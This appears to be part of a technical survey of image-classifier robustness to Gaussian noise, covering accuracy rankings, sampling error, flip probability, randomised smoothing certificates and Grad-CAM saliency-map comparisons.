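| ViT-B version | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share retained (%) | Rank | Rank difference |
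|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21k, patch 8, 224 pixels | 85.80 | 73.50 | 12.30 | 85.7 | 145 → 118 | −27 |
| 21k, patch 16, 224 pixels | 84.53 | 71.19 | 13.34 | 84.2 | 257 → 192 | −65 |
| 21k, patch 32, 224 pixels | 80.71 | 65.31 | 15.40 | 80.9 | 719 → 392 | −327 |
| 1k, patch 16, 224 pixels | 79.15 | 62.21 | 16.94 | 78.6 | 862 → 487 | −375 |
| 1k, patch 16, 384 pixels | 81.10 | 60.23 | 20.87 | 74.3 | 676 → 524 | −152 |

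In the first three rows, the version with 32-pixel patches gains by far the most places in the ranking. It does worse than the versions with smaller patches on every other measure: it loses the most points, retains the smallest share of its accuracy and has the lowest accuracy under noise.

The contradiction arises because models are packed more tightly in some parts of the ranking than in others. On clean images, ranks 257 and 719 are only 3.82 points apart, or about 120 models per point. Under noise, ranks 192 and 392 are 5.88 points apart, or 34 models per point. A model that starts in the crowded middle can pass a hundred others by losing about a point less than they do, while a model near the top has few left to pass. The large transformer ViT-L at 384 pixels lost only 10.85 points but still slipped from 59th to 61st.

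The rank difference of the 32-pixel version reflects unusually high accuracy under noise for a model of its clean accuracy. If noise had lowered every model's accuracy without changing the order, this model, which ranked 719th on clean images, would have scored about 52.5% under noise (an estimate from the models that ranked 657th and 748th under noise). It scored 65.3%, almost 13 points more. The same calculation gives the version with 16-pixel patches an advantage of only about two points. However, these results don't show that replacing 16-pixel patches with 32-pixel ones would make a classifier cope better with noise.

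The other rows of the survey support this. They contain seven pairs of models that differ only in patch size, which is either 16 or 32 pixels. In all seven pairs, the 32-pixel model has the better rank difference but the lower noisy accuracy. It loses 0.1 to 1.8 fewer points than the 16-pixel model in four pairs and 1.6 to 4.5 more points in the other three. The gain of 506 places highlighted in the abstract belongs to a 32-pixel model that reached 58.44% accuracy under noise, while its 16-pixel counterpart reached 62.21%.

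The evidence on resolution is much stronger. In the ImageNet-1k pair at the bottom of the table, the 224-pixel version gains more places, loses four points fewer and ends up about two points ahead under noise, although it started about two points behind. There are 12 such pairs in the survey, two of them with 256 pixels in place of 224. The lower resolution has the better rank difference and the smaller accuracy drop in all 12, and the higher noisy accuracy in nine. Somebody who expects this much noise would usually do well to choose the lower resolution. (If the noise went in before the resize, part of the advantage would come from the resizing itself.)

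If accuracy fell in a straight line for both versions in the same pair, their curves would cross at about half the average noise level of the test, near σ = 0.16, and the 384-pixel version would be the better choice below that level. But the ImageNet tests in the study include no noise level between 0 and 0.2. If accuracy holds steady and then falls quickly, as Seidler and Abel found for EfficientNet, the curves could cross somewhere else. Locating the crossing would require a full accuracy curve for each version.

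Whether CLIP-based models appear less robust to noise than supervised ones depends on which models are compared. All four CLIP-based ViT-B models in the survey fell in the accuracy ranking, by between 74 and 158 places, while all four supervised ones rose. However, one of the supervised models fell from 81.79% to 60.91%, a loss of 20.88 points, which is more than any of the CLIP models lost. The evidence that CLIP models are less robust is stronger when models with similar clean accuracy are compared. A supervised model that started at 85.10% reached 74.50% under noise, while a CLIP model that started at 85.29% reached 67.06%. This gap of more than seven points is in accuracy, not rank, so it does not depend on how closely the models are spaced in the ranking.

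### Newer convolutional networks beside ResNet-50

ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows much of its design and training from vision transformers, is the usual modern counterpart to ResNet-50. *Everything to the Synthetic* (2024) includes results for both on ImageNet-C at severity 5, the highest level, without adapting them to the corruptions. On average across the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 classified 18.7% of the images correctly, the small ConvNeXt-T 39.3% and the larger ConvNeXt-B 45.6%.

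ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on Gaussian noise at severity 5 (σ = 0.38) appears to be 48.0%. This is the first figure in its row of results, and the row seems to follow the benchmark's usual order, in which Gaussian noise comes first. In 2019, ResNet-50 averaged 29.1% across all five severities, so ConvNeXt-B was more accurate at the highest noise level than ResNet-50 was on average. ResNet-50's accuracy at severity 5 must have been lower than its average.

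ConvNeXt-B also retains a larger share of its clean accuracy than ResNet-50. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) gives its clean accuracy as 83.75%, which would mean that it loses about 36 points at severity 5 and retains 57% of its accuracy. ResNet-50 lost more, 47 points, even averaged over all five severity levels. The two ConvNeXt-B figures come from separate studies, which may have used differently trained copies, but an error of a few points would not change the comparison. Both points lost and share retained favor ConvNeXt-B over ResNet-50, whereas the two measures disagreed for ResNet-50 and AlexNet.

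More recent work has found similar results, though it seldom isolates Gaussian noise on the full 1,000 classes. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) scores networks for relative robustness to noise on an easier ImageNet task, where each network classifies about 98% or more of the undistorted images correctly. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.962, ResNet-101 0.877 and ResNet-18 0.752. These scores rank the networks but can't be read as accuracies at particular noise levels on the ordinary task.

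*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports an ImageNet-C score of 42.5 for CPolyNeXt-L, a new design with 57 million weights, and 42.6 for CAFormer-B36, an existing network with 99 million. Lower scores are better in this comparison, so they are presumably mean CEs over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's mean CE in 2019 was 76.7. A mean CE covers three kinds of noise as well as blur, weather and digital corruptions, so the CE for Gaussian noise can't be recovered from it.

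There may be no Gaussian noise results for some new networks, such as *OverLoCK*, a 2025 convolutional design whose largest version reaches 85.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet. *OverLoCK* (2025) tests robustness on newly collected photographs, deliberately difficult photographs, artistic renditions and sketches. Good results on these images don't show how well a network handles Gaussian noise, which damages fine detail but leaves the subject and style of the picture unchanged.

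Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy under noise. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, compares networks at a noise standard deviation of 30 (about 0.12 on the 0 to 1 scale, if the unit is grey levels). ConvNeXt scored 97.82% on clean characters and 97.81% on noisy ones, while other networks with similar clean accuracy did much worse under the noise. Characters are far simpler than photographs, so ConvNeXt's near-perfect result is weak evidence about ImageNet, but the differences between networks are a good reason to measure noisy accuracy directly.

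Given these results, ResNet-50's 2019 figures no longer represent the accuracy of convolutional networks in general. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the architecture, because the newer networks also had longer and more varied training.

### When two models cannot be told apart

An accuracy measured on a finite set of images is an estimate of the accuracy on all images of that kind. If a classifier labels a share p of n images correctly, with one noise draw per image, the standard error of p is

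SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The standard error is largest at p = 50%, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. The formula already includes the randomness of the noise, because each image gets its own noise draw. Drawing more noisy copies of each image reduces that part of the error but not the part due to the choice of images.

If two models were tested on different images, the standard error of the gap between them would be up to √2 times as large. Normally they are tested on the same images, which helps a good deal, because an image that both classify correctly (or both get wrong) contributes nothing to the gap. Let b be the number of images that only the first model classifies correctly, and c the number that only the second does. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n when the gap is small. At the 95% level, the test can't tell the models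 apart if

|b − c| < 1.96 √(b + c).

The table gives these errors and how large the gap has to be for two sizes of test set. The last column applies if exactly one of the two models is correct on 10% of the images.

| Number of images | Largest standard error of one accuracy | 95% margin | Gap needed, different images | Gap needed, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
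| 1,000 | 1.58 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

All figures after the first column are in percentage points. A one-point difference between two classifiers is usually too unreliable to use as evidence when measured on 1,000 images, but it is usually reliable on 50,000.

In the survey, for example, the smaller transformer ViT-S, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, scored 62.43% under noise at 224 pixels and 62.25% at 384, a gap of 90 images out of 50,000. This gap would be statistically significant only if b + c were below about 2,100, or 4.2% of the images. Each version misclassifies more than a third of the noisy images, so b + c is very probably higher, and the two noisy accuracies should be treated as tied. Their accuracy drops, however, were 18.96 and 21.55 points, and that difference is far too large to be sampling error.

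Small errors in measured accuracy can cause large changes in rank. When the clean accuracies of 120 models fall within a range of one percentage point, an error of 0.1 points can shift a model by a dozen places. Some of the error cancels because all the models are tested on the same images, but a rank difference of +2 or −5 is still best read as no change.

ResNet-50 lost 47.0 points of accuracy and AlexNet lost 45.1. The difference is several times the sampling error on 50,000 images, and it is also larger than the error from rounding the CE to a whole number, which is at most 0.44 points. ResNet-50 therefore did lose slightly more accuracy in points. The meaning of the relative CE of 104 is still in doubt because it compares losses in points rather than as shares of each model's clean accuracy, and testing on more images would not remove this doubt.

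Published error margins don't always measure the same thing. *NEO* (2025) reports accuracy on 512 images with ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise for two vision transformers that had not been adapted to it: 33.4% ± 0.6 for ViT-Small and 63.1% ± 0.7 for ViT-Large. A single sample of 512 images would give a 95% margin of about ±4 points for each model. The much smaller published margins must either come from averaging over repeated samples or leave out the error that comes from the choice of images. ViT-Large is more accurate under either explanation because the gap is almost 30 points, but the difference would matter when comparing models three points apart.

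The bootstrap can also give a margin of error. It draws n images from the test set at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the accuracy. After many repetitions, the spread of the results gives the margin. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) reports bootstrapped standard errors with the error rates of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer at each of the five severities. Reporting every severity preserves most of the accuracy curve. The bootstrap is especially useful for the share retained and for relative CE, because these are ratios of several measurements and have no simple formula for their error.

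Other studies repeat the whole test with different random seeds. If the classifier's weights are fixed, a new seed changes only the noise, and the accuracy on 50,000 images hardly changes. Accuracy can vary greatly between seeds if the classifier keeps adjusting itself during the test. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) compares such self-adjusting methods on ImageNet-C over ten seeds. For some of them, the standard deviation between seeds exceeds 20 points, so a single run is a poor estimate of their accuracy.

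These margins do not include differences in training. Two copies of one architecture, trained from different random starting weights, will differ somewhat in noisy accuracy even on a very large test set. A significant gap between two downloaded models therefore shows only that those two sets of weights differ in noisy accuracy. To claim that one architecture is more robust to noise than another, a researcher needs several trained copies of each.

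## Measuring the stability of predictions

A prediction is stable if it stays the same when noise is added to the image. Measuring stability does not require correct labels, because it only compares the classifier's predictions with and without noise. Experimenters can therefore measure it on unlabelled photographs, including ones from the camera the classifier will be used with.

### Flip probability and disagreement

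The flip probability at noise level σ is

F(σ) = Pr[ f(x + η) ≠ f(x) ], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where x is a photograph drawn at random. To estimate it, the experimenter classifies each clean image and one or more noisy copies, then counts the share of copies whose class differs from that of the clean image. The same count works for a single photograph. The invented red fox, which kept its class on 60 of 100 noisy copies at σ = 0.2, has an estimated flip probability of 40% at that level.

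Another measure compares two noisy copies with each other. If the classifier assigns a share p_c of the noisy copies to class c, two independent copies both land in class c with probability p_c². The probability that they disagree is therefore

D = 1 − Σ p_c².

If the classifier labels 30 of the fox image's other 40 copies "kit fox" and 10 "coyote", the disagreement is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. Disagreement is useful when no clean image exists, for example with repeated exposures of one scene in a dark room.

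The two measures can differ greatly. If noise changed the prediction to "coyote" in all 100 copies, the flip probability F would be 100% and the disagreement D would be zero. But if F is low, D must be low too, because two copies can disagree only if at least one of them differs from the clean prediction. D is therefore at most 1 − (1 − F)², or about 2F when F is small.

### Which predictions change

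The flip probability exceeds the accuracy drop by 2b + c, where b is the share of images whose prediction changes from wrong to right, and c is the share whose prediction changes from one wrong class to another.

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 photographs and one noisy copy of each.

| Clean prediction | Noisy prediction | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 630 |
| Right | Wrong | 130 |
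| Wrong | Right | 40 |
| Wrong | A different wrong class | 50 |
| Wrong | The same wrong class | 150 |

The noise changes the predictions for 220 of the 1,000 images (22%), but accuracy falls by only 9 points, from 76% to 67%. Of the changed predictions, 130 go from right to wrong, 40 from wrong to right, and 50 from one wrong class to another. The 13-point difference arises because the 40 corrections offset 40 of the new errors (8 points) and changes between wrong classes don't affect accuracy (5 points).

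In this example, noise changes 90 of the 240 wrong predictions (38%) but only 130 of the 760 right ones (17%). Real models probably behave similarly. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, found a link between an answer's stability and its correctness. If wrong answers change more easily, a classifier that makes more mistakes on clean images will tend to have a higher flip probability for that reason alone. Reporting the flip probability separately for right and wrong clean predictions would show this effect.

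Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, published such counts for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model (one that takes in both pictures and text). They shifted each picture by a few pixels instead of adding noise. Among 27,944 shifted copies, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by less than 0.3 percentage points, although about 6.2% of the answers changed.

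### Flip rates on ImageNet-P

ImageNet-P, the 2019 benchmark of slightly perturbed images, uses flip probability as its basic measure. For m noise sequences of n frames each, where frame 1 is the clean image, Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as

FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(frame j of sequence i) ≠ f(frame 1 of sequence i) ],

with i running from 1 to m and j from 2 to n. The bracket counts 1 if the two classes differ and 0 if they agree. For sequences such as rotation, the formula compares each frame with the one before it. Doing that with noise would have measured disagreement between noisy copies.

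The flip rate is a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's. AlexNet's flip probability under Gaussian noise was 23.65%. ResNet-50's flip rate was 59%, so about 14% of its predictions (0.59 × 23.65%) changed under noise that Hendrycks and Dietterich call minute.

The table gives the published scores, with flip probabilities calculated from the rounded flip rates. It also includes top-5 distances, another benchmark measure, which the next part explains. Lower is better on every measure, and AlexNet scores 100 on all of them except flip probability.

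| Network | Flip probability, Gaussian noise (%) | Flip rate, Gaussian noise | Top-5 distance, Gaussian noise | Mean flip rate, ten perturbations | Mean top-5 distance, ten perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 23.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 34.8 | 147 | 139 | 112.6 | 112.9 |
| VGG-11 | 21.0 | 89 | 98 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| VGG-19 | 17.7 | 75 | 89 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 15.8 | 67 | 85 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
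| ResNet-18 | 17.5 | 74 | 89 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.0 | 59 | 82 | 58.0 | 78.3 |

The networks clearly improved between AlexNet and ResNet-50 when measured by flip rate, but appeared to make no progress when measured by relative corruption error. These results are compatible, since ImageNet-P's noise is much fainter than most of ImageNet-C's, and AlexNet made far more mistakes on clean images, which may have raised its flip probability. Those mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because SqueezeNet was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but changed its predictions about 50% more often.

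Hendrycks and Dietterich did not define a relative flip rate that adjusts for clean accuracy, because they found no natural formula for one. They also left class probabilities out of the measure, since networks differ in how well these probabilities match the actual chance that a prediction is correct.

These results are for older networks whose accuracy is no longer competitive. A flip rate of 59 cannot be interpreted without AlexNet's flip probability, so a new study would do better to report the flip probability itself, along with the σ of the noise.

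### Changes in the five best guesses

A classifier's first guess can hold steady while its other guesses change places. The top-5 distance measures this. Let r(i) be the rank, on the noisy copy, of the class that ranked i-th on the clean image. In a simpler form that is equivalent to the published one, the distance is

d = Σ | i − min(r(i), 6) |, summed over i = 1 to 5.

Suppose the clean ranking is red fox, kit fox, coyote, grey fox, dhole, and the noisy ranking is kit fox, coyote, red fox, grey fox, dhole. The red fox moves from first to third (2 places), the kit fox from second to first (1) and the coyote from third to second (1), which gives a distance of 4. Reversing the clean ranking would give a distance of 12. The 6 in the formula means that a class counts as sixth once it leaves the top five, however far it falls. If the dhole dropped to 600th place and the other four classes kept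 their places, the distance would be 1.

AlexNet's average distance under Gaussian noise was 4.77. ResNet-50's score of 82 corresponds to an average distance of about 3.9. Its top five predictions therefore typically changed about as much as in the fox example, even though its top prediction usually stayed the same.

Whether batch normalisation appears to make predictions more stable depends partly on the measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in 2019 that it made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations. The mean top-5 distance did get worse, from 78.6 to 80.5, but the mean flip rate improved slightly. Most of the deterioration came from shifting, rotating, tilting and rescaling the images. Under Gaussian noise, the flip rate improved from 75 to 67 and the top-5 distance from 89 to 85.

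### The stability of one photograph

Two classifiers with an average flip probability of 14% can differ in how consistently they classify noisy copies of the same photograph. If every photograph changes class in 14 of 100 noise draws, two noisy copies of a photograph get different classes about a quarter of the time. If 14% of the photographs change class in every draw, each always to the same new class, and the rest never change, two noisy copies of a photograph always get the same class.

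*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* found that OverFeat's predictions under noise were close to all-or-nothing. Tabacof and Valle took 25 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, five from each of five classes, and made five adversarial versions of each. They then added noise to both the original and the adversarial image in each of the 125 pairs, with 100 draws at every noise level. When the noise was as strong as the adversarial perturbation, nearly always either all 100 noisy copies of an image kept its class or all 100 changed.

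The stability of predictions on the original images is limited evidence of robustness, because the noise was faint. It was scaled to the adversarial perturbation, whose standard deviation averaged 1.9 grey levels. Even at the highest setting, where the noise had 32 times the perturbation's variance, its standard deviation was about 0.04 on a 0 to 1 scale, half the lowest noise level in ImageNet-C.

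The pixel shifts tested by Wani and colleagues show the same pattern. Each picture had about eight shifted copies, and 6.2% of the copies changed the answer. If every copy had been equally and independently likely to change the answer, about 40% of the pictures would have had at least one change. Only 16.8% did, so the changes were concentrated in a minority of fragile pictures. The share of pictures with at least one change also grows with the number of copies, so it is unsuitable for comparing studies that used different numbers of copies.

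An experimenter can repeat the earlier goldfinch test on any photograph and plot each class's share of the noisy copies against σ. The graph shows the noise level at which the original class loses its majority and which class replaces it as the most frequent. The original class may still be the most frequent after its share drops below half.

Bell and colleagues gave this idea a formal definition. An image x is (γ, σ)-stable if

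Pr[ f(x + η) = f(x) ] ≥ γ, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

An image's γ-persistence is the largest noise level below which the image is (γ, σ)-stable at every σ. With γ = 0.5, this is the point where the original class loses its majority, but Bell and colleagues mostly used 0.7. They found the threshold by bisection, starting with one noise level at which the image is stable and one at which it isn't, then repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change. The fox in the opening example kept its class on 97% of copies at σ = 0.05 and 60% at σ = 0.2, so its 0.7-persistence must lie between those levels if the share falls steadily.

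For photographs of goldfinches, the average 0.7-persistence was 0.0155 on AlexNet and 0.0146 on VGG-16, so VGG-16 was no more stable on this class, although it is a much more accurate network. Adversarial versions of the photographs averaged 0.0049 and 0.0011, respectively. These averages are far smaller than the noise levels in the class-frequency graphs for a single goldfinch, which go up to σ = 2, and the two may not use the same scale. It is therefore safer to use the averages to compare networks and kinds of image than to compare them with the noise levels in ImageNet-C.

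Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to its adversarial version and found that it dropped abruptly where the class changed. They concluded that the boundary curves in favour of the natural image's class, because images just on either side of a flat boundary would have had about the same persistence.

If a single flat boundary lies at distance d from a photograph, the original class keeps a share Φ(d/σ) of the noisy copies, which stays above one half however large σ becomes. So the original class can lose its majority only if the boundary curves or other classes lie in several directions.

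### Randomised smoothing

The class counts for noisy copies can also provide a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g, which takes a majority vote:

g(x) = the class c for which Pr[ f(x + η) = c ] is largest.

They proved that if the winning class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then g returns the same class for every image within Euclidean distance

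R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. No adversarial perturbation shorter than R can change the vote.

The formula has the same form as the distance to a flat boundary because the worst case in the proof is a classifier with a flat boundary. Suppose an attacker shifts the photograph by δ. Of all the classifiers that give the winning class a share p of the votes at x, the one where that class loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. That class's share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier does at least as well, so the theorem doesn't need to assume anything about the real boundary of f.

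For the fox at σ = 0.05, with p = 0.97, R is 0.05 × 1.88 ≈ 0.094. A change of this length could shift one colour channel of one pixel by 24 levels out of 255. The noise vector is about 200 times longer than R.

The true p is unknown, so the procedure has to use a lower confidence bound. A count of 97 out of 100 supports only p ≥ 0.876 at 99.9% confidence, which reduces R to 0.058. A count of 97,000 out of 100,000 brings it back to 0.093. Large radii require many copies because R grows slowly with their number. Even if all 100,000 agree, R can't exceed about 3.8σ at that confidence.

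If the lower bound is below one half, the certification procedure abstains. It would abstain on the fox at σ = 0.2, where 60 votes out of 100 give a bound of about 0.44. Cohen and colleagues also describe a procedure that only predicts a class and needs less computation. It abstains if the leading class isn't clearly ahead of the runner-up. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

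"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" measures stability on 500 ImageNet images by taking a majority vote over the predictions for 100,000 noisy copies of each, which took 110 seconds per image. At σ = 0.25, the vote was correct on 67% of the images, and on 49% it was both correct and certified not to change within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Extending the radius to 3.0 required σ = 1.00 and left a certified accuracy of 12%. With only 500 images, the 49% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points.

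These results came from a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. An ordinary pretrained network would be a poor choice at high noise levels because most of its votes would be wrong. A wrong class can even win by a large majority and receive a certificate, since the certificate guarantees only that the outcome of the vote is stable, not that it is correct. An alternative to retraining is to denoise each copy before classifying it.

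The guarantee also applies only to g. An adversarial image well inside the certified radius may still fool a single run of f. g keeps its prediction because f assigns most noisy copies of that image to the original class. The two classifiers can even disagree on the clean photograph. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, likewise describes the smoothed classifier as the one that is certified. The protection requires running the vote every time, with at least dozens of noisy copies per image.

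More recent work has tried to reduce the computation required and to choose σ better. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual number of copies as tens or hundreds of thousands. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear around each image, and reports certification nearly ten times faster. Its certificates are presumably only as reliable as that approximation.

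More noise can reduce the radius R. If we treat the fox's vote shares as exact, R falls from 0.094 at σ = 0.05 to 0.051 at σ = 0.2, because the vote weakens faster than σ grows. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found that the best σ varies widely between images. They added another smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image, and they certify that choice as well. On ImageNet, their method outperformed earlier ones by 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1.0.

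### Stability in current models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test vision-language models, mostly with changes other than Gaussian noise. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not steadier. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 61.7% with 2 billion parameters to 65.4% with 4 billion, but the share of pictures with at least one changed answer also rose, from 37.6% to 47.6%. For Gemma-3, that share rose from 47.1% with 4 billion parameters to 67.1% with 12 billion. These shares include pictures with misleading text written on them, which some models treated as an instruction, so they are a poor guide to stability under noise.

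Some of the same pictures also seem to be fragile for different models. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* found that a picture's stability under one model helped predict its stability under another. The paper also used stability measurements from weaker models to predict which answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed Google model, would be correct.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) gives an example in which two models are asked whether a computer-generated picture with added Gaussian noise contains a grey sphere. Qwen3-VL-8B switched from "yes" to "no" at low noise levels, while Llama-3.2-11B answered "yes" at every level tested. One picture is not enough to rank the models, and a constant answer doesn't necessarily indicate good vision, since a model that always answered "yes" would have a flip probability of zero.

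Flip counts also miss changes that don't alter the answer. Wani and colleagues therefore tracked the margin, the gap in log-probability between a model's chosen answer and the next best one. A shrinking margin can reveal growing instability before any answer flips.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much perturbations change an image's embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes to represent it. They tested CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 family of image networks under nine perturbations, including Gaussian noise. For each image, they applied a perturbation at five strengths and found the smallest ball that contained all the resulting embeddings. The ball's radius is 0 if the embeddings are identical and can reach 1 if they scatter in all directions.

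CLIP's vision transformers had smaller radii than its ResNets of similar size under every perturbation, including noise. Average classification accuracy on the perturbed images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. But the radius can't replace a count of prediction flips for a single image, because the image's embedding may move far without crossing a class boundary, or cross one after a very small move.

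## Measuring changes in saliency maps

An experimenter can compare two predictions by checking whether they match, but has to choose how to measure the difference between two saliency maps, because they are almost never identical. The result depends on that choice, on the method used to produce the maps and on the class whose score they explain.

### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM starts from the output of a network's last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map records how strongly the network detects one learned pattern, such as a pointed ear, at each position. *Grad-CAM* uses this layer because its patterns are specific enough to tell classes apart and its maps still contain the positional information that later fully connected layers discard.

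Write Aₖ(i, j) for the response of feature map k at position (i, j), Z for the number of positions and y for the target class's score before softmax. The method has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps.
2. For every response, compute the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), the rate at which the class score rises as that response increases.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all positions.
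4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j)).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image by interpolation.

Step 4 keeps only the positions that raise the class score, since positions with negative totals probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the target class.

In an invented example, the photograph of the red fox produces two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions. The first responds to orange fur and the second to rough stone. For "red fox", the gradients in the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average to a weight of 0.5. The second map's weight is −0.2.

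| Position | Fur response | Stone response | Weighted total | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (face) | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right (edge of the wall) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom left (tail) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right (wall) | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

Suppose that noise lowers the fur response at the face from 4 to 1, raises it at the tail from 0 to 2 and does not change the weights. The Grad-CAM values become 0.5, 0.3, 1.0 and 0, so the brightest spot moves from the face to the tail. Software usually divides each map by its largest value before displaying it, so both maps peak at 1 and the viewer cannot see that the second peak was half as high as the first.

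The grids in real networks are larger but still coarse. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, while ResNet-50's has 7 by 7, so each of its positions covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image. A shift smaller than one position appears only as a change in the relative values of neighbouring positions.

ResNet-50 ends by averaging each feature map over all positions and feeding the averages into one linear layer. The gradient at every position, for every image, is therefore the linear layer's weight divided by Z. If the target class stays fixed, noise can't change αₖ, so any change in the saliency map must come from the feature maps. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have several layers after the feature maps, so noise can change αₖ as well.

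### Other ways to draw a map

An input gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value. It has the full resolution of the image but looks speckled. *Grad-CAM* found that such pixel-level maps were nearly identical for different classes in the same image.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average in step 3 with a weighted average of the positive gradients, partly to handle pictures with several objects of one class. Eigen-CAM doesn't use a class score. It displays the first principal component of the feature maps, the pattern that accounts for the most variation in them. A change in prediction therefore doesn't alter an Eigen-CAM map unless the feature maps also change.

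Three other variants differ from Grad-CAM in how they combine feature maps. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient by the response at each position, then sums the products. XGrad-CAM gives more weight to gradients at positions with strong responses. Ablation-CAM avoids gradients by setting one feature map at a time to zero and measuring how much the class score falls.

### Choosing the target class

If noise changes the prediction for a fox image from "red fox" to "kit fox", an experimenter could compute the saliency map of the noisy image for either class. The "red fox" map shows whether the evidence for the original prediction has moved, while the "kit fox" map shows the evidence for the new one. A map for the true class shows the evidence for the correct label, which differs from the original prediction if the network misclassified the clean image.

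Switching the class can change the map even when the image stays the same. If the weights for "kit fox" are 0.4 for fur and 0.3 for stone, the four values on the clean photograph are 1.6, 0.7, 0 and 0.9, so the value for the wall rises from 0 to 0.9 without any noise. Comparing a clean "red fox" map with a noisy "kit fox" map would mix this effect with that of the noise. To separate them, maps can be drawn for both classes on both images. The two "red fox" maps then show the effect of the noise, and the two maps of the noisy copy show the effect of switching class.

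*Grad-CAM* studied VGG-16's ordinary mistakes on ImageNet by making two maps for each misclassified image, one with the correct class as the target and one with the predicted class. Some errors came from ambiguous labels, and predictions that seemed unreasonable made more sense once the map for the predicted class showed what they were based on.

In the "airliner" example from the same work, the map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, and the map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat, although the probability of "tiger cat" had fallen from 0.1 to less than 10⁻¹⁶. This is possible because Grad-CAM uses a class's score before softmax, whereas the probability after softmax depends on the scores of all classes. If only the "airliner" score had risen, by about 45, the probability of "boxer" would have fallen to almost zero even though the "boxer" score was unchanged.

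The published probabilities show that scores other than "airliner" also changed. "Boxer" went from four times as probable as "tiger cat" to about 6,000 times less probable, so the difference between their scores changed by about 10. The maps still highlighted both animals, so a map that stays in place doesn't show that the class score is unaffected.

### Measures of map change

The table shows five measures for the "red fox" maps from the example. The map values are 2.0, 0.3, 0 and 0 before the noise and 0.5, 0.3, 1.0 and 0 after it. The fox occupies the left half of the grid.

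| Measure | What it compares | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman's) | Order of positions by importance | 0.11 | How far the important region moved |
| Structural similarity | Average, contrast and pattern inside small windows | 0.03 | Changes in a small region, if most of both maps is empty |
| Overlap of the top regions | Positions above a cut-off, here only the highest | 0 | Everything below the cut-off |
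| Displacement of the centre | Average position, weighted by importance | 0.56 positions | Even spreading in all directions |
| Share inside the object | Fraction of the map's total that lies on the object | 0.87 before, 0.83 after | Movement within the object |

Four of the measures show a large change, but the share of saliency inside the object barely changes because the face and the tail are both part of the fox. That small change would be the right result if the only question were whether saliency had moved to the background.

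Rank correlation weights the order of the least important positions as heavily as that of the most important ones. Step 4 of Grad-CAM also sets many positions to zero, and the correlation can depend on how the software ranks these ties. Structural similarity is 1 for identical maps. The 0.03 comes from treating the whole grid as one window and leaving out the small constants that normally prevent division by zero. In windows that are empty in both maps, these constants make the similarity 1, so two maps with small, separate bright spots can still get a high average.

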